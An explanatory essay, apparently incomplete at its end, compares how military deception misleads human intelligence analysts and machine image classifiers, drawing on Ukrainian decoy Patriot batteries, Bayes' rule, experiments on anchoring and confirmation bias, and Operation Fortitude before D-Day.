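# How deceiving an intelligence analyst differs from deceiving a machine classifier

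## What it means to deceive an observer

Military deception is the deliberate misrepresentation of reality to gain an advantage over an opponent. The observer is whoever the deceiver sets out to mislead. For most of history, that was a person, such as a scout, a commander, or an analyst who interprets imagery, signals and reports. Armed forces now use computer programs as observers too. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes a common arrangement in which algorithms scan satellite and drone feeds and alert a person when they detect an object of interest. In *The Future of Deception in War*, Ryan and Singer (2025) treat deception as an attempt to mislead the human mind, the machines that people rely on, or both.

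Many of these programs are classifiers, which are trained on labelled examples to assign an input, such as a radar image, to one of a set of classes. Whether a method that misleads an analyst also misleads a classifier depends on how the analyst and the classifier each use the evidence.

### A dummy Patriot battery

Ukraine has only a handful of Patriot batteries, an American air defence system it depends on against Russian ballistic missiles. The Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, by U.S. Army air defence officers Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, opens with an undated scene from eastern Ukraine. A Russian drone crew, guided by electronic intelligence from a satellite, films a site that analysts judge to be a Patriot battery. The crew picks out a launcher, a generator and the radar. A strike team given the coordinates destroys the radar with attack drones,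 and Russian state media celebrate on Telegram. The next day, a Patriot in the same area shoots down a ballistic missile. Russian military bloggers rewatch the footage and notice an odd generator, interceptor missiles that seem to be wooden, and a man calmly driving a tow truck up to the wreck.

In this example, the Ukrainian unit is the deceiver, and the drone crew and the analysts working with it are the observers. The observers were looking for a signature, the measurable traces that identify an object, such as its shape, heat, radar return or radio emissions. The unit produced a signature by using a decoy, an object made to be mistaken for something else. The launcher, generator and radar served as cues, the features of the input that an observer uses to reach a verdict. The unit wanted to cause a decision to strike the decoy, which was made of wood and scrap.

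A decoy of this kind can be fairly crude. Jamming and air defences have pushed both sides towards cheap drones with poor video, and at that resolution painted wood, metal and salvaged parts look real enough. Real Ukrainian batteries transmit as little as they can, so a silent dummy does not stand out. A team also stays near the decoy, moves its pieces around and tends to it after a strike, which gives the Russians false confidence in their assessment.

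Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, distinguish three goals of deception: to condition the observer's beliefs, to influence the observer's actions through those beliefs, and to benefit from those actions. They argue that success should be measured only by the benefit. Alexander and Burlison apply much the same standard when they write that a decoy has served its purpose by the time anyone identifies it, because the real unit has already fired or moved.

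It is harder to say how often this works. Russian officials claimed that Russia had destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, but Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using them. Alexander and Burlison take the mismatch as a sign that the decoys work. Decoys probably explain some of it, but wartime officials also exaggerate, and the number of working batteries is not public. The two officers also want American commanders to have decoys and the authority to use them, which may affect how they read the evidence. When Stars and Stripes (2026) reported their proposal in June, Iranian attacks had recently destroyed expensive American radars in the Middle East.

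### Hiding the real and showing the false

The Ukrainian unit hid a real battery while displaying a false one. Grant and Henderson's *Evaluating Deception Theories for Applicability to Cyber Operations* summarises a general scheme that the deception theorists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley built on this pairing. A deceiver can hide a real thing by masking it (screening it or blending it into the background), repackaging it (giving it the cues of something else) or dazzling (breaking up its pattern of cues). A deceiver can show a false thing by mimicking (making one object resemble another), inventing (building a false object from scratch) or decoying (offering a rival object that draws more attention).

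Whaley held that every deception combines a way of hiding with a way of showing, which gives nine types, and he fitted an exhaustive list of magic tricks into them. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) points out that nobody had shown that independent judges would sort the same tricks in the same way. The scheme is still useful, for instance in showing that the thing hidden may be an absence. *Russia Installs Dozens of Fake S-300 and S-400 Systems in Far East*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that a Japanese imagery analyst known as AS-22 found dummy air defence launchers in Russia's Far East and concluded that they hid the transfer of real ones to the west. Sutton, in *OSINT*, describes the same substitution at Sevastopol, where inflatable launchers appeared on a site after the real S-400 missiles had left.

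What counts as hiding depends on the observer. Russian forces have painted military trucks with zebra stripes, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). Todd Humphreys of that laboratory explains that such trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, so a program may fail to recognise them. A person can still recognise a striped truck, and the stripes make it rather conspicuous.

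### Confusion and false certainty

Deceivers also differ in the state of mind they want to produce. In the variant Daniel and colleagues call "ambiguity-increasing", or A-type, the deceiver adds plausible alternatives until the observer delays a decision or spreads forces thinly to cover every contingency. Their example is Plan Bodyguard, the Allied cover plan for the 1944 Normandy landings, which included invented threats to Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. Partly because of these threats, Hitler kept troops in Norway and the Balkans that he needed in France.

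The other variant, "misleading" or M-type deception, reduces ambiguity by making one wrong alternative attractive. Before Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, it passed off the build-up on the border as an exercise linked to the invasion of Britain. The deception also built on Stalin's expectation that an ultimatum would come before any attack. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) uses the same two types and describes the enemy misled by the ambiguity-reducing type as "especially certain and very wrong". This type is harder to plan because the planners must know in detail how the enemy collects and processes intelligence. For either type, the commander first decides what advantage the deception should bring, and the planners work out what the enemy would have to do and believe to produce it. They then write a deception story, which is the false account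 of their own forces or intentions that they want the observer to piece together. They write it from the enemy's point of view, so that it reads like an enemy intelligence estimate.

In practice the two types overlap. Daniel and Herbig suggest treating outcomes as a continuum from convinced misdirection to utter confusion. Fortitude South was the Allied effort to pass off Normandy as a preliminary to a larger landing at the Pas de Calais. They put it about three quarters of the way towards misdirection just before D-Day, because the Germans expected Calais but still guarded other stretches of coast. Dummy batteries can produce either outcome. One convincing dummy makes a drone crew confident that it has found a real battery. Many dummies, once the enemy knows they exist, make it doubt every battery it finds, including the real ones.

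### How an analyst and a classifier reach a verdict

An analyst usually works on a question over time, and many of these questions concern what a foreign leader or army intends. According to Heuer's *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), the situation is ambiguous, information arrives in small increments, and decision makers want an interpretation within two or three days of an event.

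Arms Control Wonk's *Whither the Iranian S-300?* is a small example of this work. The writer measures a launcher in an overhead image at about 15 to 16 metres and matches it to launchers for the S-300, a Russian-made air defence system, seen earlier near Isfahan. At a second site, the support equipment helps to confirm the identification, which thus draws on older images and knowledge of how such units deploy. What looks like an Iranian-made launcher stands near the first one, so the writer suggests that Iran may be combining what remains of its different systems. The writer also warns that both launchers could be decoys, and notes that radar imagery could settle the question because an inflatable or wooden launcher would look different in it.

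A basic classifier takes one input, such as a patch of a satellite image, and computes a score for each label on a fixed list, perhaps 0.91 for "launcher", 0.07 for "truck" and 0.02 for "other". It then reports the highest-scoring label, or raises an alert if the score for "launcher" passes a threshold. It can answer "dummy launcher" only if the developers put that label on the list. Unlike an analyst, it keeps no record of yesterday's image and has no information about why a launcher would be at that location. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its scores fit the labels on the example images. Features that predicted the label in those images gain weight, whether or not they are part of the object.

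Older doctrine has no obvious place for a machine classifier. The U.S. Army instructs planners to target the enemy decision maker and to treat sensors and intelligence services as "conduits" to that person. It calls any point in a conduit that aggregates, synthesises or biases information a "filter", and a classifier fits that description well enough. Grant and Henderson prefer a definition of deception that includes non-human observers, and they leave it to philosophers whether software has anything like cognition. For a battery commander's purposes, a classifier has been deceived when someone has arranged for it to output the wrong label and a person or weapon acts on that label, whether or not the classifier has anything like cognition.

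### Bayes' rule in odds form

A simple formula makes it possible to compare the two kinds of observer. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's research on probability, set it out for his colleagues. As Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, explains, an observer weighing two hypotheses should revise the odds between them like this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

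The prior odds express the observer's expectation, meaning what the observer thinks likely before seeing the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Zlotnick's example is a report that foreign troops have deployed to a border. Suppose an analyst considers this twice as probable if war is imminent as if it is not, and had previously put the odds of war at 1 to 4. Then:

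1/4 × 2 = 1/2

The odds are now 1 to 2, so the probability of war has risen from 20 to 33 per cent. An analyst who started at odds of 4 to 1 would reach 8 to 1, or 89 per cent, after the same report.

A deceiver can work on either the prior or the likelihood ratio. If the deception story agrees with what the analyst already expects, a little false evidence is enough, and the historical record suggests that this is the easier way to mislead people. The deceiver can also weaken true evidence by pushing its likelihood ratio towards 1. German divisions on the Soviet border should have counted heavily in favour of an attack. Once an exercise seemed a good explanation for them, they were nearly as probable without an attack as with one, so the odds hardly moved. Zlotnick describes the same effect in the run-up to invasions generally. An analyst who has concluded that a big power is only bullying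 its neighbour will consider troop movements almost equally likely whether or not an invasion is coming.

Bayes' rule separates an analyst's prior expectation from the weight of new evidence, but analysts have trouble keeping the two apart. Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, refugees reported objects resembling medium-range missiles near Havana. Zlotnick suggests that an analyst who doubted these reports may well have done so because sending missiles there seemed foolish of the Soviet Union. Such an analyst would count the same expectation twice, once in the prior and again in the low weight given to the reports.

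The formula fits a classifier more loosely. The nearest thing it has to a prior is how often each label occurred in the training data, and this contains nothing about the enemy's plans. A deceiver without access to the training data cannot change it. The weights on features play roughly the part of likelihood ratios. The parallel is easiest to see after taking logarithms, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* does, because the multiplication then becomes addition:

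log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, adds a constant to a weighted contribution from each feature. If nearly everything shaped like a launcher in the training images was a launcher, that shape gets a large weight. Wooden dummies are about as likely to have the shape as real launchers, so once they appear, the shape no longer helps tell the two apart, but the classifier's weight for it doesn't change.

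This makes the supposed contrast between the two observers testable. Deceivers mislead people largely by exploiting their expectations and the way they weigh evidence, and they mislead classifiers with cues that training taught them to treat as strong evidence. The Patriot case already makes this difference look less sharp, because the drone crew also saw the shape of a launcher and gave it the weight it would deserve if there were no dummy launchers.

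### What the object is and what the enemy will do

Part of the contrast between analysts and classifiers comes from comparing different tasks. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes an officer briefing on a photo reconnaissance mission. The officer first reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is close to plain fact. He then calls it "almost certainly" a military airfield. This judgement is well supported, because all the aircraft on the field are military and the support area resembles those at known bases. Kent puts the probability at about 90 per cent. Finally, the officer says the country could extend the runways and use the field as a strategic staging base, and possibly or probably will. There is almost no direct evidence for this, and the country's leaders may not yet have decided.

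An image classifier can help identify a runway or an aircraft, but its labels do not normally include what a government will decide next year, which no photograph shows. Analysts both identify objects and estimate future decisions, and Kent thought the most important passages of intelligence writing consist mainly of estimates. Analysts' expectations can also affect estimates the most because, as Heuer notes, preconceptions have more influence when the evidence is more ambiguous.

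Stalin's misjudgement in 1941 and a program's mislabelling of a painted truck involve different questions as well as different observers. Stalin was judging another government's intentions from months of conflicting reports, while the program was naming an object in one picture. An analyst who has to say whether a few seconds of blurred video show a launcher is in a position much closer to the program's, and may make the same mistake for the same reason. To find out which differences come from the observer, one has to give the person and the program the same images and ask them the same question.

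## How expectation misleads an analyst

Two people who expect different things can see different objects in the same blurred image. Heuer, a CIA veteran then working at the Naval Postgraduate School, based his account of deception on this effect. He thought expectation misleads analysts most under the usual conditions of intelligence work, where evidence is ambiguous and deadlines are short.

### How a first impression becomes fixed

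In Heuer's account, analysts are among the first people to look at a new problem, when there is the least evidence. They have to explain the event quickly, so they rely on what they already believe about how events normally go in the country concerned. Their explanation becomes their first impression. Further reports then arrive a few at a time, each too weak to overturn that impression and vague enough to be read as fitting it. By the time the combined evidence points elsewhere, the analysts have absorbed it piece by piece without ever considering it together. Once they have put a view in writing, they and their employer also have an interest in keeping to it.

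Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much this can cost. Suppose an analyst puts the odds of an attack at 1 to 20, or just under 5 per cent. Ten independent reports then arrive, each 1.5 times more probable if an attack is coming than if it is not. The first report should raise the probability only to 7 per cent, which hardly seems worth a change of view. But all ten together should multiply the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58:

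1/20 × 58 ≈ 2.9

The odds are now nearly 3 to 1 in favour of an attack, a probability of 74 per cent. Now suppose that the analyst can always think of an innocent explanation and so treats each report as only 1.1 times more probable if an attack is coming. After ten reports, this analyst has reached only about 11 per cent. (Ten reports that all go back to one source would deserve much less weight, so an analyst also has to check where they come from.)

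Psychologists use the term anchoring when people estimate something from a natural starting point, adjust the estimate as information comes in, and stop too soon. Knowing about this tendency does not seem to cure it. Heuer cites an experiment in which Alpert and Raiffa showed people their bias and urged them to overcome it on new questions, but the bias persisted. He suggests that analysts might put aside all earlier judgements and think the problem through again, but admits that no experiment shows that people can do this.

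Heuer's most extreme example comes from the Second World War, when British intelligence controlled several German agents and tried to discredit one so that the Germans would trust the others more. The Germans refused to believe that the agent had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved. Heuer concludes that leaks do less harm to a deception than planners fear, because an observer who already believes the story will explain away contrary evidence.

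### Early blur and later recognition

Some of the clearest laboratory evidence that first impressions interfere with later ones comes from experiments with blurred pictures. In 1964, Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed viewers eight colour slides that gradually sharpened, and the viewers said what they saw. Each slide began at one of three degrees of blur and sharpened over 13, 35 or 122 seconds, stopping short of full focus (Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues, 2020, *Object Recognition's Garden Path*). The more blurred a slide was at the start, the less likely viewers were to identify the object at the end. In a second experiment, described in *Object identification in preschool children and adults* (Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff, 2005), some viewers watched pictures go from extreme to moderate blur and others watched the reverse. Those who watched the pictures sharpen did far worse at identifying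 them.

Snodgrass and Hirshman found in 1991 that telling viewers their guesses about fragmented pictures were wrong made no significant difference. This counts against Bruner and Potter's view that viewers form a guess and keep it until something plainly contradicts it. Rohrlich and colleagues therefore suspect a more basic error, in how the viewer first groups the parts of the picture. In a study from 1964, people looking at a blurred photograph of a black puppy merged it with its own shadow and guessed that it was a bull, a hog or a grand piano. Others took an aerial view of a motorway interchange for something seen from the front. A viewer who has grouped the parts wrongly can drop one guess after another and still not reach the right answer.

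In seven experiments, Rohrlich and colleagues found that blurred first views delayed recognition even when successive views of an object were at least 105 seconds apart. Fragmented pictures, which give less sense of an overall shape, did not cause a significant delay. Bernstein and colleagues tested 48 children aged three to five and 16 adults, and degraded the pictures by blurring them, adding noise, cropping them or shrinking them. They found interference at every age and with every method, though shrinking caused the least.

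The people in these experiments were mostly students and children naming everyday objects, and each trial lasted seconds or minutes. Heuer argues by analogy when he applies the finding to analysts who follow a crisis for weeks. He repeated several psychological experiments informally with classes of intelligence analysts and reports that they worked, but he gives no figures. The experiments are much more like the work of a drone crew, which may first see an object as a small blurred shape and then fly nearer. A crew that mistakes a wooden dummy for a launcher at long range may need a clearer picture to recognize the dummy than a colleague who sees only the last few frames. The Russian bloggers spotted the wooden Patriot missiles on a second viewing, once they had a reason to doubt the strike.

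### Magruder's principle and Whaley's cases

If people hold on to their beliefs like this, a deceiver should use what the observer already believes. Military writers call this Magruder's principle: it is generally easier to get opponents to keep an existing belief than to change it.

Terrain, weather and the balance of forces often make one plan of attack obvious to both sides. The attacker can carry out that plan and try to persuade the enemy to expect something else, or encourage the enemy to keep expecting it and attack elsewhere, as the Allies did in Normandy in 1944. Heuer thinks reinforcing the existing expectation is far easier. It also leaves more room for error, because the enemy will fit even a clumsy or misdirected message into what it already believes.

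Sometimes a deceiver must change the enemy's mind, and then the same mental habits protect the enemy. Heuer advises such a deceiver to begin with evidence so strong that the enemy has to take the new idea seriously, and to follow it quickly with more. He thinks planners who send small hints first and save the dramatic evidence for last will usually fail, because by then the enemy may have overlooked the hints, forgotten them or fitted them into another explanation.

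The usual evidence for Magruder's principle comes from Barton Whaley, who collected historical cases of surprise and deception. A 1980 CIA study used 232 military engagements from his work, which included 131 deceptions. Of these, 110 relied on something the enemy already believed. Surprise followed in 106 of those 110 cases (96 per cent) and in 17 of the other 21 (81 per cent).

This is weaker support than it looks. Planners played on existing beliefs in 84 per cent of the deceptions, which shows that they preferred the method, but they may have preferred it whether or not it worked better. Only the difference in success rates, 96 per cent with the method and 81 per cent without it, bears on whether it worked better, and that difference depends on eight failures, four in each group. Reclassifying two of the four failures in the smaller group as successes would cut its failure rate from 19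 to under 10 per cent and remove most of the difference. Some reclassification is plausible, because a historian judging what a general believed in 1941 already knows whether the general was surprised.

The cases are also a convenience sample of those that historians had described in enough detail to use. Heuer notes that successful deceptions attract historians and the public. A deception that nobody noticed or that changed nothing is much less likely to be recorded, so the true success rates were probably lower in both groups. Even if the figures are accurate, deceivers who worked against the enemy's expectations achieved surprise four times out of five. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that such deceptions are very difficult, unless planners tried them only when they had some other advantage.

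Heuer uses an earlier set of Whaley's, with 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91 per cent of the cases in which somebody attempted it, and 79 per cent of the cases exploited the victim's preconceptions. These figures are not independent confirmation, since both sets come from Whaley's research and probably share many cases. The most useful result in the smaller set is that no deceiver had perfect security. Every victim had some more or less specific warning, which fits Heuer's view that people can explain away a good deal of evidence. This result doesn't prove that victims dismissed the warnings because of their expectations, since a busy headquarters may miss a warning for many other reasons. Heuer admits that it is hard to prove that a particular mental tendency caused a particular historical mistake.

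### Conditioning and false alarms

A deceiver who finds no useful expectation can create one by repetition. In February 1942, the German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau and the cruiser Prinz Eugen left the French port of Brest and sailed home through the English Channel. The Germans needed to jam British coastal radar while the ships passed, but sudden heavy jamming would have warned the British. So they started jamming well before the breakout and gradually increased its duration. British operators became used to the interference and put it down to atmospheric conditions, so on the day of the breakout it did not alarm them as it should have.

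The Germans had changed the likelihood ratio of a true cue. Suppose that heavy interference once appeared on one ordinary day in 50, but on almost every day when the Germans were moving ships past the radar. Seeing it would then multiply the odds of a German operation by nearly 50. Once the interference appears every day, it is about as probable without an operation as with one, so the ratio falls to about 1 and the cue no longer carries any information.

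This differs from the stubbornness Heuer describes. The operators were wrong about the cause of the interference but right that it had become routine. They had learned from a series of examples that the enemy controlled. Of the ways to mislead a person, this is perhaps the most similar to training a classifier on examples that do not match the conditions in which it is later used.

False alarms can make analysts more sceptical of later warnings. Many governments keep a watch office, whose staff look out for signs of an attack. Heuer expects them to overestimate the chance of whatever they are watching for, because they have studied the signs and rehearsed the scenarios. It should therefore be very hard to convince them that nothing is happening. But a deceiver could provoke them into several alerts when no attack is coming, so that they and their superiors are more sceptical of the next one.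 Heuer offers this as a possibility and gives no historical case of it. The method is risky for the deceiver, because each false alarm may also lead the enemy to move troops or improve its defences.

### October 1973

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel when they attacked on 6 October 1973, although Israel had reports of their preparations. According to Heuer, the Israelis believed that the Arab states would not attack while they lacked the air power to control the skies. This belief was reasonable and had a good deal of evidence behind it. But Egypt did not need to control the skies for the limited crossing of the Suez Canal it had planned, because ground-based air defence missiles would protect its forces. Egypt also passed off its build-up at the canal as an exercise, as Germany had done in 1941. An Israeli analyst who thought war impossible for the time being had little reason to doubt this.

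Conditioning by an earlier false alarm may have contributed to Israel's surprise when Egypt attacked in the autumn of 1973. Israel had partly mobilised that spring in response to similar Egyptian preparations, and no attack had come. Whether or not Egypt intended the false alarm, it made another costly mobilisation harder to justify in the autumn.

American analysts also failed to foresee the attack. According to Heuer's summary of the intelligence agencies' later review, analysts hastily compared each day's reports with those of the day before. They produced assessments as if on an assembly line and did not systematically consider the accumulated evidence. This fits the arithmetic of the ten reports fairly well, because an analyst who compares today only with yesterday sees ten small changes and misses how much they add up to.

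Abraham Ben-Zvi compared the 1973 war with four other surprise attacks: Pearl Harbor, the German attack on the Soviet Union, China's intervention in Korea, and its attack on India in 1962. He distinguished long-standing strategic assumptions, such as the Israeli belief about air power, from tactical indicators, meaning specific reports of preparations. In all five cases, there were tactical indicators of an attack, but people discounted them because they conflicted with the strategic assumptions. Ben-Zvi concluded that intelligence services should give tactical indicators more weight.

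Heuer accepts that people reject unwelcome information too readily, but points out that Ben-Zvi studied only failures. Governments also see alarming troop movements that turn out to be manoeuvres or bluff, and an analyst who discounts those because of a long-standing assumption is right. We don't know how many such cases there were, so we can't tell whether Ben-Zvi's advice would have prevented more surprises than it caused false alarms. More false alarms would also make the next real warning easier to dismiss.

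### What experienced image readers miss

Historical cases cannot show what an analyst would have concluded from the same evidence with different expectations, but experiments come closer. Some of the best-known experiments on expert image readers come from medicine, where radiologists search scans for small abnormalities much as imagery analysts search for vehicles.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* summarises an experiment by Drew and colleagues in which 24 experienced radiologists looked for lung nodules in five CT scans. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and an average of ten nodules. In the last scan, the researchers faded a picture of a gorilla in and out over five images, close to a nodule. The gorilla was 48 times larger than the average nodule, but 20 of the 24 radiologists did not report seeing it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking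 showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it.

Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while occupied with another task. The gorilla was dark and the nodules were bright, so a radiologist searching for nodules had good reason to ignore dark shapes. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five studies of the effect in radiology, and some used unexpected findings that, unlike a gorilla, can occur in a patient and would matter if missed, such as a large breast mass.

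The radiologists missed the gorilla because their task determined which cues they attended to, not because they were holding on to a false belief about the patient. A deceiver can use this to hide something by giving it cues that the analyst is not searching for. A program may fail in much the same way, since one trained only to find nodules has no label for a gorilla. But a person can at least recognise the gorilla once someone points it out.

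Finding one thing can also make a person miss another. Radiologists who have noticed one abnormality are less likely to notice others in the same image, an error known as satisfaction of search. If imagery analysts make the same error, a conspicuous decoy may protect a real launcher nearby even if they soon recognise it as a decoy. Training can help somewhat. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that radiologists learn to look for important findings outside the main purpose of a scan, and that some have specific search strategies for this.

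How common an analyst expects an object to be also matters. People tend to miss a larger share of the objects they search for when those objects are rare. This is sensible up to a point. Suppose that only one in 1,000 blurred shapes is a launcher, and that a certain outline is 50 times as likely for a launcher as for anything else. The odds that a shape with this outline is a launcher are then about 1 to 20, so an analyst who passes over it will usually be right. But the analyst will also pass over most of the real launchers that show only this outline. An army with few launchers benefits from this even if it builds no decoys.

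### Confirmation bias in working analysts

People show a similar tendency, called confirmation bias, when they judge written evidence. They look for evidence that supports what they already believe, or give it more weight than it deserves. Most experiments on confirmation bias have used students and short puzzles. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) found only one earlier study that used a complex analytical task, by Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner in 1989.

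Tolcott and his colleagues had pairs of U.S. Army tactical intelligence analysts read a battlefield scenario, choose the most likely of three routes for an enemy attack and state their confidence. The analysts then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral. The reports should have left the analysts about as confident as before, but their confidence tended to rise whichever route they had chosen. They usually recognised contrary reports as contrary but gave them less weight than supporting ones. They often treated contrary reports as neutral, and sometimes as enemy deception.

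Cheikes and colleagues wanted to know whether people misread contrary evidence or merely underrate it. They recruited 24 employees of a research corporation, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. The participants studied the 1989 explosion that killed sailors in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. The three possible causes were a crew member ramming the powder bags in too hard, a spark of static electricity, and a device planted by the gun captain. The participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. After each round they divided 100 points among the causes and rated, from −2 to +2, how strongly each piece of evidence contradicted or supported each cause.

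For evidence to count only once, its rating should not depend on how much the reader already favours a cause. But the participants' confidence in a cause after one round correlated with their ratings of the evidence for it in the next, at about 0.31 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). They took evidence against a cause as evidence for it, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings. Mostly, they scored evidence for a cause they favoured higher than similar evidence for one they did not. The example of the ten reports assumed this error, with the analyst reading each report correctly but giving it too little weight.

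The correlation does not prove that the earlier belief caused the later rating. Someone who knows a lot about static electricity might have good reasons both to favour that cause at the start and to rate the later evidence for it highly. Cheikes and colleagues also looked for anchoring, using evidence arranged so that the early rounds favoured the other two causes but the total favoured static electricity. Most participants did not move to static electricity by the end. But they disagreed with the researchers about how strong some of the evidence was, so they may have had good reason not to. The researchers call their support for anchoring weak.

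The correlation was 0.23 among people with analytical experience and 0.47 among those without. The groups were tiny, so this is weak evidence that experience protects analysts. Half the participants had used the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method Heuer designed to counter confirmation bias. An analyst using it makes a table of hypotheses and evidence, marks where they conflict, and favours the hypothesis with the fewest conflicts. Among the inexperienced, the correlation was 0.19 for the seven who used the method and 0.77 for the five who did not. Those five account for nearly all of the apparent benefit of experience. Among the experienced analysts, the method made no significant difference.

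Later trials of the method have been no more encouraging. Dhami et al. (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts either to learn and use it or to work as they normally would, on a problem with four hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence. The trained analysts were no more accurate than the others. But few analysts in either group had simply added up the supporting evidence, so there may have been little of that bias to remove. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* reports that Whitesmith (2019) found the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrives.

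More recent results also suggest that the bias is less common than Heuer feared. Researchers gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets four short problems, each with two hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence. Their choices showed that about 66 per cent had balanced the evidence for and against, 19 per cent had relied only on supporting evidence and 15 per cent only on contrary evidence. Most participants also changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. However, the problems stated how strongly each piece of evidence was consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, so participants did not have to judge the strength of the evidence, which is where Cheikes and colleagues had found the bias. They also had no earlier opinion to defend.

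*Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with most of one European country's national risk analysts, who forecast threats such as wars and pandemics, and a matched group of master's students. Training reduced the analysts' confirmation bias, so they must have had some beforehand. This result is more hopeful than Heuer's view that warning people about a bias does little good.

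It is uncertain whether professional analysts differ much from other people. Whitesmith's meta-analysis, in *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, found no compelling evidence that confirmation bias or the order of evidence affects intelligence analysis differently from other kinds of analysis. If the effects are the same, experiments on students are a better guide to analysts than critics of those experiments allow. But the analysts in the Tolcott and Cheikes experiments faced no opponent. A deceiver who knows what an analyst expects can keep supplying supporting evidence, which the analyst will overrate, for as long as the deception has to last.

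## How a false story holds together, and what suspicion does to it

To mislead an analyst for weeks, a deceiver has to supply many pieces of evidence that fit together. A dummy tank alone suggests only that a tank may be there. The deceiver also needs a story that explains why the tank is there and links it to radio traffic, agents' reports and a general's reputation, so that each makes the others easier to believe.

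### Why a coherent story persuades

Heuer notes that people tend to trust a small body of consistent evidence more than a larger body that contains some contradictions. This can be a mistake. Suppose that each of several independent reports either doubles or halves the odds of an attack. Four reports that all point to an attack multiply the odds by 2⁴, or 16. Twelve reports, nine pointing to an attack and three against it, multiply them by 2⁶, or 64, so the mixed set is stronger evidence of an attack.

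Heuer concludes that a deceiver should control as many of the enemy's sources as possible, to keep them from contradicting the false story. This is slightly at odds with his view that observers explain contradictions away. Perhaps contradictions do the most harm to a deception before the observer has settled on an interpretation.

People also simplify when a source is only fairly reliable. They either reject its report or accept it and then reason as though it were certain. In a long story this error compounds. If each of five independent links has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. An analyst who accepts the links one at a time and forgets the doubt about each will end up nearly certain of the whole story. Extra detail makes a story less likely to be true, even when it makes it more persuasive.

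People also want events to have a cause, and a story gives them one. Heuer thinks people overestimate how far other governments follow a coherent plan, and overlook blunders, badly executed orders and bargaining between departments. A planned deception has the order that analysts expect because somebody designed it, and it is often tidier than the evidence left by a real operation.

People are bad at noticing what a story leaves out. In an experiment by Fischhoff and colleagues, some participants saw a full diagram of the ways a system could fail and others saw one with parts missing. The second group should easily have noticed the gaps but did not, and their judgements suffered. Heuer infers that a deceiver risks less by omitting something than by showing something incorrect.

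How much an absence should count depends on the chance of seeing the thing if it were there. Take an analyst who puts the odds that an army is in a certain district at 4 to 1. If the army is there, aerial photographs have an 80 per cent chance of showing its camps. If it is not, they have a 10 per cent chance of showing something that looks like camps. The photographs show nothing, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.9:

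4 × 0.22 ≈ 0.89

The probability falls from 80 to 47 per cent. But if few reconnaissance aircraft get through, the two chances might be only 5 and 1 per cent. The ratio is then 0.95/0.99, and the probability falls only to 79 per cent. Fighters that keep the enemy's aircraft away therefore make it harder to discover that an army is imaginary, in addition to protecting real armies.

### Impressions that outlast their source

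People can keep believing a story after learning that part of it was false. In a 1975 experiment by Ross and colleagues, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The experimenters told some participants, chosen at random, that they were doing well and the rest that they were doing badly, then explained that they had fixed the scores in advance. Even so, the participants kept their impressions of how good they were at the task, and people who had only watched kept their impressions of the participants' ability.

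Heuer's explanation, which he calls somewhat speculative, is that people invent causes for what they hear, and these causes still seem plausible after the evidence is discredited. Someone told that she had a high score might attribute it to a talent for reading people, and she may still believe she has that talent after learning that the score was false.

If intelligence officers think in the same way, the impressions a double agent created may persist after they learn that the enemy controls him. Officers also have more ways to defend those impressions than the participants had, such as arguing that the agent's information was true anyway or doubting the report that exposed him. However, Heuer's officer is hypothetical, and the experiment concerned people's opinions of themselves. An intelligence service that exposes a double agent can also assign someone with no stake in the case to review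 everything he sent.

### Building the threat to Calais

Fortitude South, the false threat to Calais, started from the Germans' existing belief that an invader would need a port almost at once. According to a despatch in The Gazette, the Germans therefore fortified the ports first, and then the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. Calais was also on the direct route to Germany.

According to the Liberation Trilogy's *A Bodyguard of Lies*, the original invasion plan had three aims for the Germans. They were to expect the main assault at or east of the Pas de Calais, remain unsure of its date, and keep as many forces as possible in that area for at least 14 days after the landing. The planners wanted them to be sure of the wrong place but confused about the time.

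The core of the story was the First U.S. Army Group, an invented command in south-east England under a real general, George Patton, whom the Germans considered the most capable Allied commander. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, describes three channels through which the Germans could learn of it:

- **Double agents.** By August 1940, Britain controlled every German agent in England, and a body called the Twenty Committee coordinated what they reported. (Twenty in Roman numerals is XX, a double cross.) The most important was Juan Pujol, code-named Garbo, a Spaniard who ran a network of 27 imaginary sub-agents. Another, Brutus, was a Polish air force officer who claimed to be a liaison officer at Patton's headquarters.
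- **Radio.** From 24 April 1944, a small team imitated the message traffic of an army group of more than 150,000 men.
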